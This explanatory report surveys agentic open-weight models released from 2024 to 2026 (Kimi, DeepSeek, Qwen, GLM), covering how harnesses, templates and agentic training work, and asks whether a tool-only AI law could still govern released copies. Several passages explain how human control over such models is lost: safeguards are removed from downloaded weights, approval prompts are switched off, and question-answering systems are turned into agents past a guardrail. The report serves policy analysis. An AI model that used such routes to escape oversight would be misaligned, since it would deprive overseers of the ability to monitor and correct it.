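# Agentic open-weight AI models, 2024 to 2026, and whether a tool-only rule could still reach them

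## What are agentic open-weight models, and what would a tool-only rule forbid?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers in China, the United States and Europe have released many of them since 2024. When connected to ordinary software, the newer ones can search the web, write and run code, and work through long tasks without anyone approving each step. Some researchers would prefer to use AI only as a tool that answers or assists while people make the decisions. A law requiring this would come after copies of these models had spread, so it matters what those copies contain and which uses of them advocates of tool AI object to.

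### The file, and what its release gives up

A trained language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) puts the count at billions or trillions, and describes training as adjusting them repeatedly until the network scores well on some task. The weights are not instructions like those in an ordinary program, and nobody can read them to find out what the model will do. But any computer with enough memory can load them, take in text and calculate what text should come next.

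The developer of an open-weight model gives customers the file of weights, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the file and has customers send their text to its machines. An open-weight model need not be open source, since the developer may keep the training data secret and attach a restrictive licence.

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, ban users who abuse it, patch the safeguards when somebody finds a way round them and, if things go badly enough, withdraw the model. It can do this because every request passes through its own computers. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. Users can then remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Taking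 down the developer's download page doesn't affect those copies, and nobody has to install a safer version if the developer publishes one.

This permanence is also part of the appeal of open weights. The benefits AISI lists include being able to host a model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or retire it. A hospital might choose an open-weight model because no vendor can switch it off, but that same property would trouble a regulator.

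A government can act on future models through a fairly small number of developers, but models already released are held by whoever downloaded them.

### How a file becomes an agent

A model on its own only produces text. To carry out a task, it needs a harness, which is software that performs the actions specified in that text and feeds the results back to the model. For example, a programmer has a calendar program that is failing one of its automatic tests. She types "fix the failing test" into the harness and lets it run.

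The harness sends the model her sentence and a list of the available tools, which can read a file, edit a file or run a command. The model first outputs a tool call to run the tests. This is a piece of structured text that has no effect until the harness acts on it. The harness runs the tests and adds the result to the conversation, which shows that the program gave 28 days for February 2024 instead of 29. The model then requests the calendar file, and the harness adds its contents to the conversation. Next, the model outputs an edit that gives February 29 days whenever the year divides by four. The harness makes the change, and the model requests the tests again. This time a different test fails, because 1900 divides by four but was not a leap year. After another edit and another run, all the tests pass. The model then outputs a closing message with no tool call, so the harness stops.

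In 2023 the programmer would have pasted the model's code into her editor and the error messages back into the chat herself. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Agentic Loops* (2026) describes that routine and argues that removing this manual step is the entire idea behind coding agents. The software developer Simon Willison, who once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter, eventually settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025). The conversation so far acts as the agent's short-term memory, and the loop has a stopping condition.

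That definition leaves out whether a person approves each step, which matters for a tool-only law. Willison notes that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code require the user's approval by default before running almost any command, but users can turn this off. He finds the approvals tedious and thinks they make the agent much less effective at solving problems by brute force. From here on, "agent" means a model running with the approvals off. The same weights in the same harness can be either a supervised assistant or an agent, depending on that one setting.

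Harnesses are also easy to obtain. The core loop of mini-swe-agent, a popular example, is about 100 lines of code (Gulati 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). Its only tool is a command line, and it works with models that have no built-in format for tool calls because it extracts commands from their ordinary replies. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software faults reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, uses mini-swe-agent to compare models on equal terms. Such a simple harness will not turn a bad model into a good agent, and how the developer trained the model to act matters a great deal. But a law to suppress harnesses would target software that a competent programmer can write from memory.

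### Where the advocates of tool AI draw the line

The terms "tool" and "agent" go back to Holden Karnofsky, who was running the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a group worried about superhuman AI. He wrote that a tool works out which action would best serve some measure and reports its working to the user, while an agent works out the same action and executes it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driver free to ignore it. He would permit a tool of any intelligence, and even let it gather data through a fixed set of safe operations. He wanted security measures to prevent people from launching unsafe agents.

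Eric Drexler draws a different line in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposes that AI should develop as a wide range of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or steering a car. These services can include agents, provided they are stable and stick to their task. Drexler would use guidelines, not a ban, to steer developers away from general agents that rewrite themselves without limit, and he says explicitly that the guidelines need not slow anyone down.

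Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. His term "Tool AI" covers most other systems, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, or a highly intelligent general system that only answers questions. He would prohibit full artificial general intelligence, and anything beyond it, until developers could show that they could control it. He would enforce this through licensing, hard caps on computation, and strict liability, which holds developers responsible for harm without proof of fault. The cap on the computation behind any model's output would start at 10^27 operations, more than any existing model had used when he wrote.

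The last of the four comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. It argues that people could lose control of an AI only if it has all three. Its alternative, "Scientist AI", is intelligent but has no goals, and can only estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Bengio and his colleagues would permit that, and would tolerate narrow agents whose limited abilities keep the risk small. They would not build superintelligent general agents unless someone finds a way to make them safe by design. They call for legislation and treaties but do not draft a ban.

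These four would disagree about the calendar repair. Karnofsky's tool would have displayed the edit and left the programmer to apply it, so by his definition an agent did the job, though hardly an unsafe one. Drexler would accept it as a bounded service. Aguirre's answer would depend on the model's capability, because he would regulate a weak assistant more lightly even if it were general and autonomous. Bengio and his co-authors would ask whether the system can do much besides fix code, and an open-weight language model usually can. The relevant kind of tool-only regime for released models is a law or treaty that permits AI that answers or assists under human direction and forbids general autonomous agents. This is stricter than anything Drexler proposed, and stricter than Aguirre's scheme because it would forbid the weak assistant too.

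Both 2025 proposals acknowledge this problem. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn their Scientist AI into an agent with the same loop as in the calendar example. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, have outside software carry out the answer, and feed in what happened. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that blocks dangerous questions, backed by law, but a user who has the weights on their own machine can leave out the guardrail.

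### Why tools tend to become agents

This shows only that people can turn tools into agents. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will, for two reasons.

One is economic. A human overseer limits how fast a system can run. If the overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. As the AI improves, the person holds the system back more and contributes less. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. For years the human helped by choosing among the program's suggestions, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

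The other reason is that agents should be better at thinking. A system that can choose what data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source will tend to beat one that cannot make those choices. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent that takes no action except to communicate is a tool. A world that uses only tools is therefore an unstable equilibrium, because anyone who switches to agents gains an advantage.

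The proof is weaker than it looks. As Gwern says, it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act. It also compares performance, but the case for tools never depended on their performing better. Someone who fears a rare catastrophe can accept every step of the proof and still want a tool. Language models also get much of their knowledge from predicting existing text, and Bengio and colleagues point out that this training does not by itself make a system goal-directed.

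The economic half of Gwern's argument has held up well. Karnofsky thought in 2012 that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, but by 2025 Bengio and colleagues were describing the leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents. Willison's impatience with approval prompts is a small-scale example of the trading-desk argument. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of disaster may slow the change, "but the pressure will always be there". The developer of a closed model can resist that pressure for every customer by not offering an autonomous mode. With open weights, each user decides separately whether to keep approvals on, and those who switch them off get more work done.

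### Four meanings of "beyond reach"

None of this yet shows that released models are beyond the reach of a tool-only rule. "Beyond the reach" could mean four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

It could mean that copies survive. This seems almost certain for any popular model because, as Aguirre notes, software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. But a copy does nothing unless someone runs it, and a ban can be worth having even if it doesn't eliminate every copy.

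It could mean that people can still run them. Running them takes hardware, which Aguirre would regulate because the specialised chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make. A government that cannot find a model's file may still be able to find the hardware if the model needs a rack of these chips, but not if it runs well on a laptop.

It could mean that the models have dangerous capabilities. An unsupervised agent that repairs calendar software breaks a tool-only rule but hurts nobody. If all existing models could do only harmless work like this, the law could fail to stop many violations and still achieve its purpose. But if some can break into company networks unaided, even a few violations matter.

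Or it could mean that the stock can improve. Anyone with the weights can train them further to make a derivative with new abilities or habits. A law might deter that, since training takes data, skill and computing power. Better harnesses are harder to prevent, because they don't change the weights. The paper *SWE-agent* (2024) tested a model on 300 software faults, first with the standard Linux command line and then with a set of commands designed for the model. The agent solved 10.7 percentage points more of the faults with the new commands, using the same weights. The models tested, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were closed and are now old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a 2026 release. Still, the stock could become more capable even if nobody trained or fine-tuned the released models again.

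## What distinguishes an agent-trained release from a chat model?

A tool-only law that treated agentic models differently from chat models would need a way to tell them apart. The weights are unreadable, so a regulator would have to look at the small text files developers publish with them, at what developers disclose about training, or at how a model performs on tasks.

### Tool calling in 2024

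Open-weight models could call tools well before they could finish long tasks. An early example is Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere. *Model Card for C4AI Command R+* includes an example in which a user asks for the biggest penguin in the world. The model has two tools, a web search and `directly_answer`, which is for cases that need no search, such as when the user only says hello. The model outputs a short structured list containing the name of the search tool and the query "biggest penguin in the world".

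Cohere trained the model to do this with supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good output) and preference fine-tuning (training towards outputs that people prefer). It used one specific prompt template and warned that departing from it would probably make the model perform worse.

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 followed later in 2024. Llama 3.1 had built-in names for a web search, the Wolfram Alpha calculator and a code interpreter, according to *Function Calling*, part of the documentation for llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer. Users of the popular serving program vLLM could not use function calling with Qwen2, the generation before Qwen2.5, because vLLM had no code for recognising that model's calls, according to Qwen's *Function Calling*. Qwen2.5 came with a format that vLLM could recognise.

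In 2024, developers mostly tested whether a model's tool calls were correct. Ruder's *Command R+* describes tests of tool use in conversation and of single function calls. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists four tool-use benchmarks, all for function calling, and its coding benchmarks ask for short programs. A year later, the emphasis had moved to whether the model completed a task. *Kimi K2* (2025), by Bai, Bao, Charles and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports how often the model repaired real software and completed jobs at a command line. Moonshot had also trained the model on such tasks and rewarded it for succeeding.

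### What the released files contain

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a language model continues text whether or not it has been trained to chat. The chat template is a short text file that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers to show where each speaker starts and stops. A template for tool use also has a place for the list of available tools and a "tool" role for results, alongside the usual user and assistant roles. Many models also have special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a tool call so that software can find it.

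Each entry in the list of tools is a function schema, which gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. Developers write these schemas in different formats. Moonshot uses the programming language TypeScript because it is compact, but included the more common JSON format in part of K2's training data so that other people's harnesses would work without changes.

Suppose a harness offers Kimi K2 a weather function. To call it, the model outputs `functions.get_weather:2` and then `{"location": "Beijing"}`, with special tokens around each part. The 2 means this is the third call in the conversation, because the counter starts from zero. Serving software such as vLLM contains a parser that uses the special tokens to extract the function's name and arguments, then passes them to the harness. The harness runs the function and adds a message in the tool role, headed "Results of functions.get_weather:2",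 with text such as "12°C, light rain" underneath. The model then continues.

A user named CaryH posted that call in a support thread because vLLM was printing it as text instead of running it. NVIDIA lists separate parsers for Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 4, Mistral and other families, and using the wrong one can make a capable model look useless.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how bad this can get. An engineer ran a test of 4,000 requests on Kimi K2. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, but the same model on vLLM produced 218. In most of the failures, vLLM had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model just continued the text. The template also turned some empty messages into stray brackets, and the parser threw away calls whose labels lacked the prefix `functions.`. Once Moonshot had corrected its template, the number of valid calls rose to about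 1,000. Over 300 calls still failed, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools from earlier in the conversation that were no longer on offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the "enforcer", which blocks any token that would break the declared format. Nobody retrained the model at any point.

The last marker in the files is whether the template keeps the model's reasoning after a tool returns its result. Many recent models write out this reasoning before they act. DeepSeek-AI (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that it used to discard the reasoning, which forced the model to think through the whole problem again after every call. V3.2 keeps the reasoning until the user sends a new message.

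This can make a large difference. MiniMax (2025), another Chinese developer, tested its M2 model with and without its earlier reasoning. Keeping the reasoning raised the score from 64 to 87 on a customer-service test and from 31.4 to 44.0 on a web-browsing test, but only from 67.2 to 69.4 on software repair. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, the company's later report also found a consistent benefit, but software engineering was among the areas that gained most. Keeping the reasoning therefore seems to help, but how much it helps with any given kind of work is less certain.

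Anyone can edit a chat template. In *Add tool calling support to chat template*, Xenova proposed adding 26 lines to one text file and removing four to give a small model a tool-calling template. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* offers replacement templates for Qwen models that users can install by pasting them into a settings panel.

### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2

Agentic training needs trajectories, which are records of a model working through a task. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) defines a trajectory as a sequence of actions and observations that ends in a final response, written (a₁, o₁, …, a_H, o_H, y). The calendar repair was a short trajectory in which the actions included edits and the observations included test results. A developer needs many trajectories and a way to tell good ones from bad.

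Real services are expensive to connect and often private, so Moonshot simulated much of what it needed. It first collected more than 3,000 real tool descriptions from GitHub, all written for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. It then generated over 20,000 synthetic ones by starting from broad categories, such as financial trading or robot control, and working down to particular applications.

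Next, the team created thousands of agents by pairing different sets of tools with different instructions. It generated tasks for each agent, from simple to complex, and wrote a rubric for each task defining success. A language model then played the user, with a personality and speaking style, while a simulator stood in for the tools. The effects of each call carried over to the next, and the simulator sometimes returned a partial failure that the agent had to handle.

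Finally, another language model judged each trajectory against the rubric and discarded the failures. Moonshot used the rest for supervised fine-tuning. The pipeline could produce tens of thousands of training examples with little human writing.

A model that learns from invented tools may be learning from unreliable simulations. *ToolVerse* (2026) notes that environments simulated by language models often suffer from hallucination, inconsistency and poor tracking of state. Bai and colleagues concede that simulation is not fully faithful, and for coding and software engineering they used real sandboxes, which are isolated computers where code runs.

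Those sandboxes also made reinforcement learning possible. This method adjusts the model according to how its own attempts turn out, rather than training it to imitate attempts that have already succeeded, as supervised fine-tuning does. The team turned reported bugs and proposed fixes from GitHub into tasks with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code works. Its system could run over 10,000 sandboxes at once.

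The arithmetic is fairly simple. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt receives a reward *r*. If two attempts out of ten pass the tests, and a pass is worth 1, then the average reward *r̄* is 0.2. The passes are 0.8 above average and the failures 0.2 below it. For each attempt, Bai and colleagues minimise the square of

*r* − *r̄* − τ log(π_new / π_old),

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the updated and the previous model assign to that attempt. The square is smallest when the logarithm equals (*r* − *r̄*)/τ. Training therefore makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely, and the constant τ limits how far each update goes. If all ten attempts pass or all ten fail, every difference is zero and the model learns almost nothing. Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard are a waste of computing power for this reason.

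Some developers train models to format calls correctly as well as to complete tasks. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a call in the wrong format immediately ends the attempt with a negative reward. Otherwise, the model gets a reward of 1.0 for completing the task, 0.1 for completing part of it, and 0 for failing.

### How DeepSeek trained V3.2

DeepSeek used a similar comparison between attempts, but its report gives more detail about where the tasks came from. The company used about 85,000 tasks and spent more than 10 percent as much on post-training as on pre-training.

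The largest group was 50,275 search questions. To create each question, one agent researched an obscure subject and wrote a question with its answer. Several other agents then tried to answer it, and another agent checked all the answers. DeepSeek kept the question only if the original answer was right and all the others were wrong, so the remaining questions were hard and had known answers.

Another 24,667 tasks involved repairing software. DeepSeek searched millions of GitHub records for bug reports paired with the changes that fixed them, and an agent installed the software so that its tests would run. An environment was usable only if the human programmer's fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no others. The model also had 5,908 problems in mathematics, logic and data science to solve by running code.

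The remaining 4,417 tasks took place in 1,827 synthetic environments. DeepSeek's example is a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, with no repeated city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the day's restaurants must cost under 350 yuan in total and have ratings of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost under 120 yuan. A suitable combination is laborious to find, but a short program can check one quickly.

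An agent built each of these environments. It filled a database with information from the internet and wrote tools for looking things up, such as one that lists the hotels in a city. It then wrote a task, a program that solved the task using only those tools, and a program that checked the solution. Once the solution passed the check, the agent made the task harder and repeated the process. DeepSeek then had its model attempt each task 100 times and kept the tasks that the model solved at least once.

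On a sample of 50 of these general tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded on 12 percent at the first attempt and GPT-5 on 62 percent, so the tasks were not trivial. When DeepSeek trained a model with reinforcement learning on the synthetic general tasks alone, the model improved on three benchmarks that used other tools. A model given reinforcement learning only in search and coding did not. Skill with tools evidently carries over to tools that the developer never trained on, at least when the training is varied enough. A regulator therefore couldn't infer which tools a released agent can operate from a list of the tools in its training.

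### What the benchmarks measure

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mainly tests whether a model makes correct function calls. In an example from *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a model asked to work out five years of compound interest has to choose the right function and fill in the principal, rate and period. BFCL converts the call into a syntax tree and checks its structure and the types of its arguments, as *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains. Newer versions include harder tasks. *RC-GRPO* (2026) describes 200 of them, typically three to ten turns long, set in simulated file systems, support desks and social media accounts.

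Tau-bench adds a simulated customer and a set of rules. A passenger might ask an airline agent to change the destination of a booking, and the agent has to question the passenger, check the rules on fees and cabin classes, and make the change correctly. In the later tau²-bench, the customer has tools too, so the agent must sometimes guide the customer through a repair.

SWE-bench Verified counts how many bugs a model can fix in a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, including compiling code, training models and configuring systems, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Each task has an instruction, an isolated environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. Terminal-Bench is much closer to agentic work than BFCL is, although *TerminalWorld* (2026) cautions that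 high scores on such benchmarks may not reflect competence at the routine jobs people do in a terminal.

Each of these scores measures a model and a harness together. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, Kimi K2 scored 30.0 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 8.3 percent in Moonshot's own harness. In Terminus, the benchmark's standard harness, GPT-4.1 led by 30.3 percent to 25.0. Either comparison alone would be misleading about how the two models rank in general.

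Even BFCL requires some matching of software to model. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) used a specific parser for each model and could not determine the call format used by Velvet, an Italian model family. On tau²-bench, the tester must choose a model to play the customer, and DeepSeek used V3.2 itself when testing V3.2. Harnesses don't always matter this much. V3.2 scored between 72 and 74 on SWE-bench Verified in several of them.

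### Could a law use these markers?

A definition based on the files would catch many models that are poor agents. Xenova's 26 lines make a small model look like a tool user whether or not it can do anything useful with the results. High function-calling scores are not much better evidence. *Close the Loop* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with specialised training scored 61.7 on BFCL, just above GPT-5.2 at 60.4, but this does not show that the small model is the better agent. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) observes that a model can get nearly all of the simplest BFCL calls right and still fail the multi-turn parts.

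Large models can be false positives too. Moonshot tested several models on SWE-bench Verified in two ways, with their extended reasoning turned off. In one, the model wrote a single patch without running any tests. In the other, it worked as an agent with a command line and an editor. These are the percentages of faults fixed at the first attempt:

| Model | Single patch | As an agent | Difference |
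|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 65.8 | +14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8 | 54.6 | +13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6 | 38.8 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4 | 34.4 | −5.0 |

Qwen's *Key Concepts* documents a tool-calling template for Qwen3, but the 235-billion-parameter version did worse when it could explore its environment and test its work. Some of the gap may come from a harness that suited K2, but the template did not make Qwen3 good at this kind of work.

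Counting a model's tool calls would not help distinguish an agent-trained release from a chat model either. *WildClawBench* (2026) records a run in which Kimi K2.5, a later Moonshot model, made 117 tool calls in 15 minutes on a task about software contributors and scored zero.

Checking the files would also miss good agents, since harnesses such as mini-swe-agent work without a built-in call format. Qwen's *Function Calling* guide for Qwen3 describes function calling as "essentially implemented using prompt engineering", so a user can write the necessary instructions by hand. The harness in *MiroFlow* (2026) defines its call format in the opening instructions and returns the results as user messages, so the template needs no tool role.

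Terminus 2, the standard harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0, doesn't need function calls either. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), GPT-5.5 operated a terminal through it by sending keystrokes and solved 21 of 36 tasks. GPT-5.5 is closed, but DeepSeek's results suggest the same holds for open-weight models. With its reasoning mode off, V3.2 scored 37.1 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the Claude Code harness and 39.3 percent in Terminus, which passes results back as user messages. Deleting the tool role from V3.2's template before release would have changed very little about what the model can do in Terminus.

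These models probably all had agentic training, so they show only that the file markers are dispensable. The best single marker is reinforcement learning on multistep tasks with a check on whether the model succeeded. Moonshot and DeepSeek both used it to get a model that finishes jobs, and it takes deliberate effort. It would also separate models that look alike from outside. For example, DeepSeek made a variant of V3.2 called Speciale that learned only from reasoning problems, and a rule about architecture or size could not tell the two apart.

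The marker has serious weaknesses, however. The weights carry no label showing how a model was trained, so a regulator would depend on what developers disclose. Developers describe their methods freely now because agentic ability attracts users, but they would have good reason to stop if disclosure brought a ban. A developer could also avoid the definition by fine-tuning a model on successful trajectories from another agent, without any reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek found that models trained on the output of its specialist models performed only slightly worse than the specialists. The definition would also cover some harmless systems, such as a small model whose only agent training was in changing airline bookings.

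A regulator who doesn't trust the developer's documentation could test the weights directly by giving the model long tasks in a sandbox and counting how many it finishes. This would catch the model trained on copied trajectories without flagging the one that only has the right template. But GPT-4.1 scored 8.3 percent in one harness and 30.3 percent in another, so a single test could easily miss a capable agent. Testing in several harnesses and taking the best result would help, but it would still give only a lower bound on the model's ability, and somebody may write a better harness after the regulator has cleared the model.

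## What have Chinese developers released?

Chinese developers advertise their recent agentic models as agents on the download page, so a regulator would rarely need a sandbox to identify them. Most of the well-known releases belong to four families: Qwen from the internet company Alibaba, DeepSeek from the company of the same name, Kimi from Moonshot AI, and GLM from Z.ai (Zhipu AI). All four turned towards agents within a period of about six weeks in 2025.

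### The summer of 2025

DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, both from late 2024, were general chat models. They could write code, and Qwen2.5 could call tools, but neither company promoted its model mainly as an agent that could work unattended. DeepSeek-V3 was also not very good as an agent. In Moonshot's software-repair tests, even the March 2025 version did little better working as an agent than it did otherwise.

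Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025 and presented it as a model for agents. Later that month Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder, a coding model meant for use in a harness, and Z.ai released GLM-4.5, which it described as a foundation for agents. In August DeepSeek released V3.1, which it called a first step towards an era of agents.

Alibaba's general-purpose models moved toward agentic use later than its coding model did. The Qwen team titled its February 2026 announcement *Qwen3.5: Towards Native Multimodal Agents*, where "multimodal" means the model accepts images as well as text. By August the team was describing Qwen3.8 as "designed to carry complex, multi-step tasks through to completion".

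### Claims about unattended work

Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026 under the title *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*, comes with the clearest claim about how many hours a model can work. According to *GLM-5.1*, an unofficial guide, the model built a complete Linux desktop environment in a single eight-hour run. In another task, it sped up a program that searches for similar items in a database. It kept finding improvements for more than 600 rounds and 6,000 tool calls, and the final version was six times as fast as the best result from a single session.

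These showcase runs suggest that GLM-5.1 can keep working usefully for the length of a working day, but they don't measure how often it fails on jobs of that size.

Moonshot has mostly described its models' work by the number of actions they take rather than the hours they run. Its Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, can divide a job among as many as 100 sub-agents working in parallel, which make up to 1,500 tool calls between them. Moonshot says this takes as little as a quarter of the time a single agent would need. Willison (2026) asked K2.5 to split the building of a software plugin into ten tasks for parallel agents. It produced ten realistic tasks and identified the dependencies between them, but he did not have the agents carry them out.

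The model card for K3, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, describes long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight" on work that includes compilers and chip design, but again gives no figure in hours. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives an example from the next version, which had to make a simulated human body with 402 muscle components walk. At first the figure collapsed within seconds. Over 167 "missions" and 420 reviews, K3.1 Pro analysed the results, diagnosed faults and revised the software controlling the body. When changing the training reward failed to improve the arm movements, it ran separate experiments on the simulator instead. The figure eventually walked for 11.2 seconds.

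The walk was short given the work involved, but the process matters more here than the distance. The programmer's agent in the calendar example needed a test to check whether it had succeeded. K3.1 Pro also had to work out why its approach was failing and what to try next, which is much closer to what opponents of autonomous agents worry about.

DeepSeek has said less about how long its models can work. When it released its V4 models in April 2026, it said that they were already doing agentic coding inside the company, and its September announcement of V4.1-Flash does not include a figure in hours. The Qwen3.8 model card also has no such figure, but its footnotes list the time limits that Qwen set for its tests. The model had up to five hours for each task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, eight on an in-house coding test and twelve on PaperBench, which involves reproducing published AI research. According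 to the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai allowed that model ten hours and 600 turns on Terminal-Bench 3.0. Many runs probably end well before the limit, but these developers now think it worth letting a model work unsupervised for up to half a day.

### Better agents without bigger models

Much of the progress in 2026 came from training existing models further. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 81.0 for GLM-5.2, and 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, up from 46.2. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning and some changes to its internal layers.

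The change was even larger for DeepSeek's smaller V4 model. The April preview of V4-Flash solved 61.8 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, and the 31 July version solved 82.7 percent. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek retrained the model without changing its structure or size.

Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had the base of GLM-5.3, a much better agent. They may not have been able to make GLM-5.3 themselves, since they lacked Z.ai's training tasks and perhaps its computing power. But a regulator who cleared a model because it performed poorly on release would be judging its post-training as much as the base model.

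Small models have also caught up with much larger ones. Alibaba says Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from April 2026, beat the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, then two months old, on all the major coding benchmarks. The smaller model is a 55.6-gigabyte download, compared with 807 gigabytes for the larger one. Willison ran a 16.8-gigabyte compressed copy of the smaller model on his own machine.

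Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters, scored 53. The index covers more than agentic work, so the two models may be further apart on long tasks. Willison found that the smaller model "defaults to wildly overthinking things", but he still calls it truly astonishing.

### Dates, sizes and scores

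Nearly all these models have a mixture-of-experts design, which means they contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. Kimi K3, for example, selects 16 of 896. Its 2.8 trillion total parameters determine how much storage it needs, while the 104 billion active ones largely determine how much calculation each token takes. Context length is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can process at once. It limits how much of a long task an agent can use before the harness has to summarise or discard some of the text.

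| Release | Weights available | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context | Agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1T | 32B | 128K | SWE-bench Verified: 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 685B | 37B | 128K | SWE-bench Verified: 70.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 1T | 32B | 256K | SWE-bench Verified: 71.4 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 744B | 40B | 200K | SWE-bench Verified: 72.8 |
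| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 16 February 2026 | 397B | 17B | 256K | — |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 753B | 40B | 1M | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 81.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | 1M | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 31 July 2026 | 304B | — | 1M | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 82.7 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 12 August 2026 | 2.4T | 95B | 256K, extensible to 1M | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 86.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | 753B | 40B | 1M | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 88.2 |
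| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 552B, plus 196B in lookup tables | 8B for input, 16B for output | 1M | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 31.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | 1M | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 65.7 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December 2026 | 35B, plus 20.5B in embeddings | 3.8B | 1M | — |

Sources disagree about the size and date of GLM-5.3. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in a "744B class", but Hugging Face counts 753 billion parameters in the GLM-5.3 file. The Hugging Face figure is better because it describes what people download. SemiAnalysis dates GLM-5.3 to 14 August, whereas *GLM-5.3* (2026), a page from the hosting company Featherless, lists the model as published on 25 August.

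Release dates are confusing partly because a model often has two. Moonshot put K3 on its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. For K3.1 Pro, the dates were 23 October and 4 November, or a day later in Beijing. Alibaba began selling access to Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August (Quartz, 2026) and released the weights nine days later. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers three days before everyone else.

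After opening a model to customers, the developer can still decide not to publish it. A regulator who wanted to stop a release would have between three and twelve days in these cases, and sometimes none. DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash and opened it to customers on the same day.

According to DeepSeek (2026), the company began sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash on 14 September because outside tests had found the newer model better, faster and cheaper. But DeepSeek had already published the V4-Pro weights, including an updated version in August, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can still run it.

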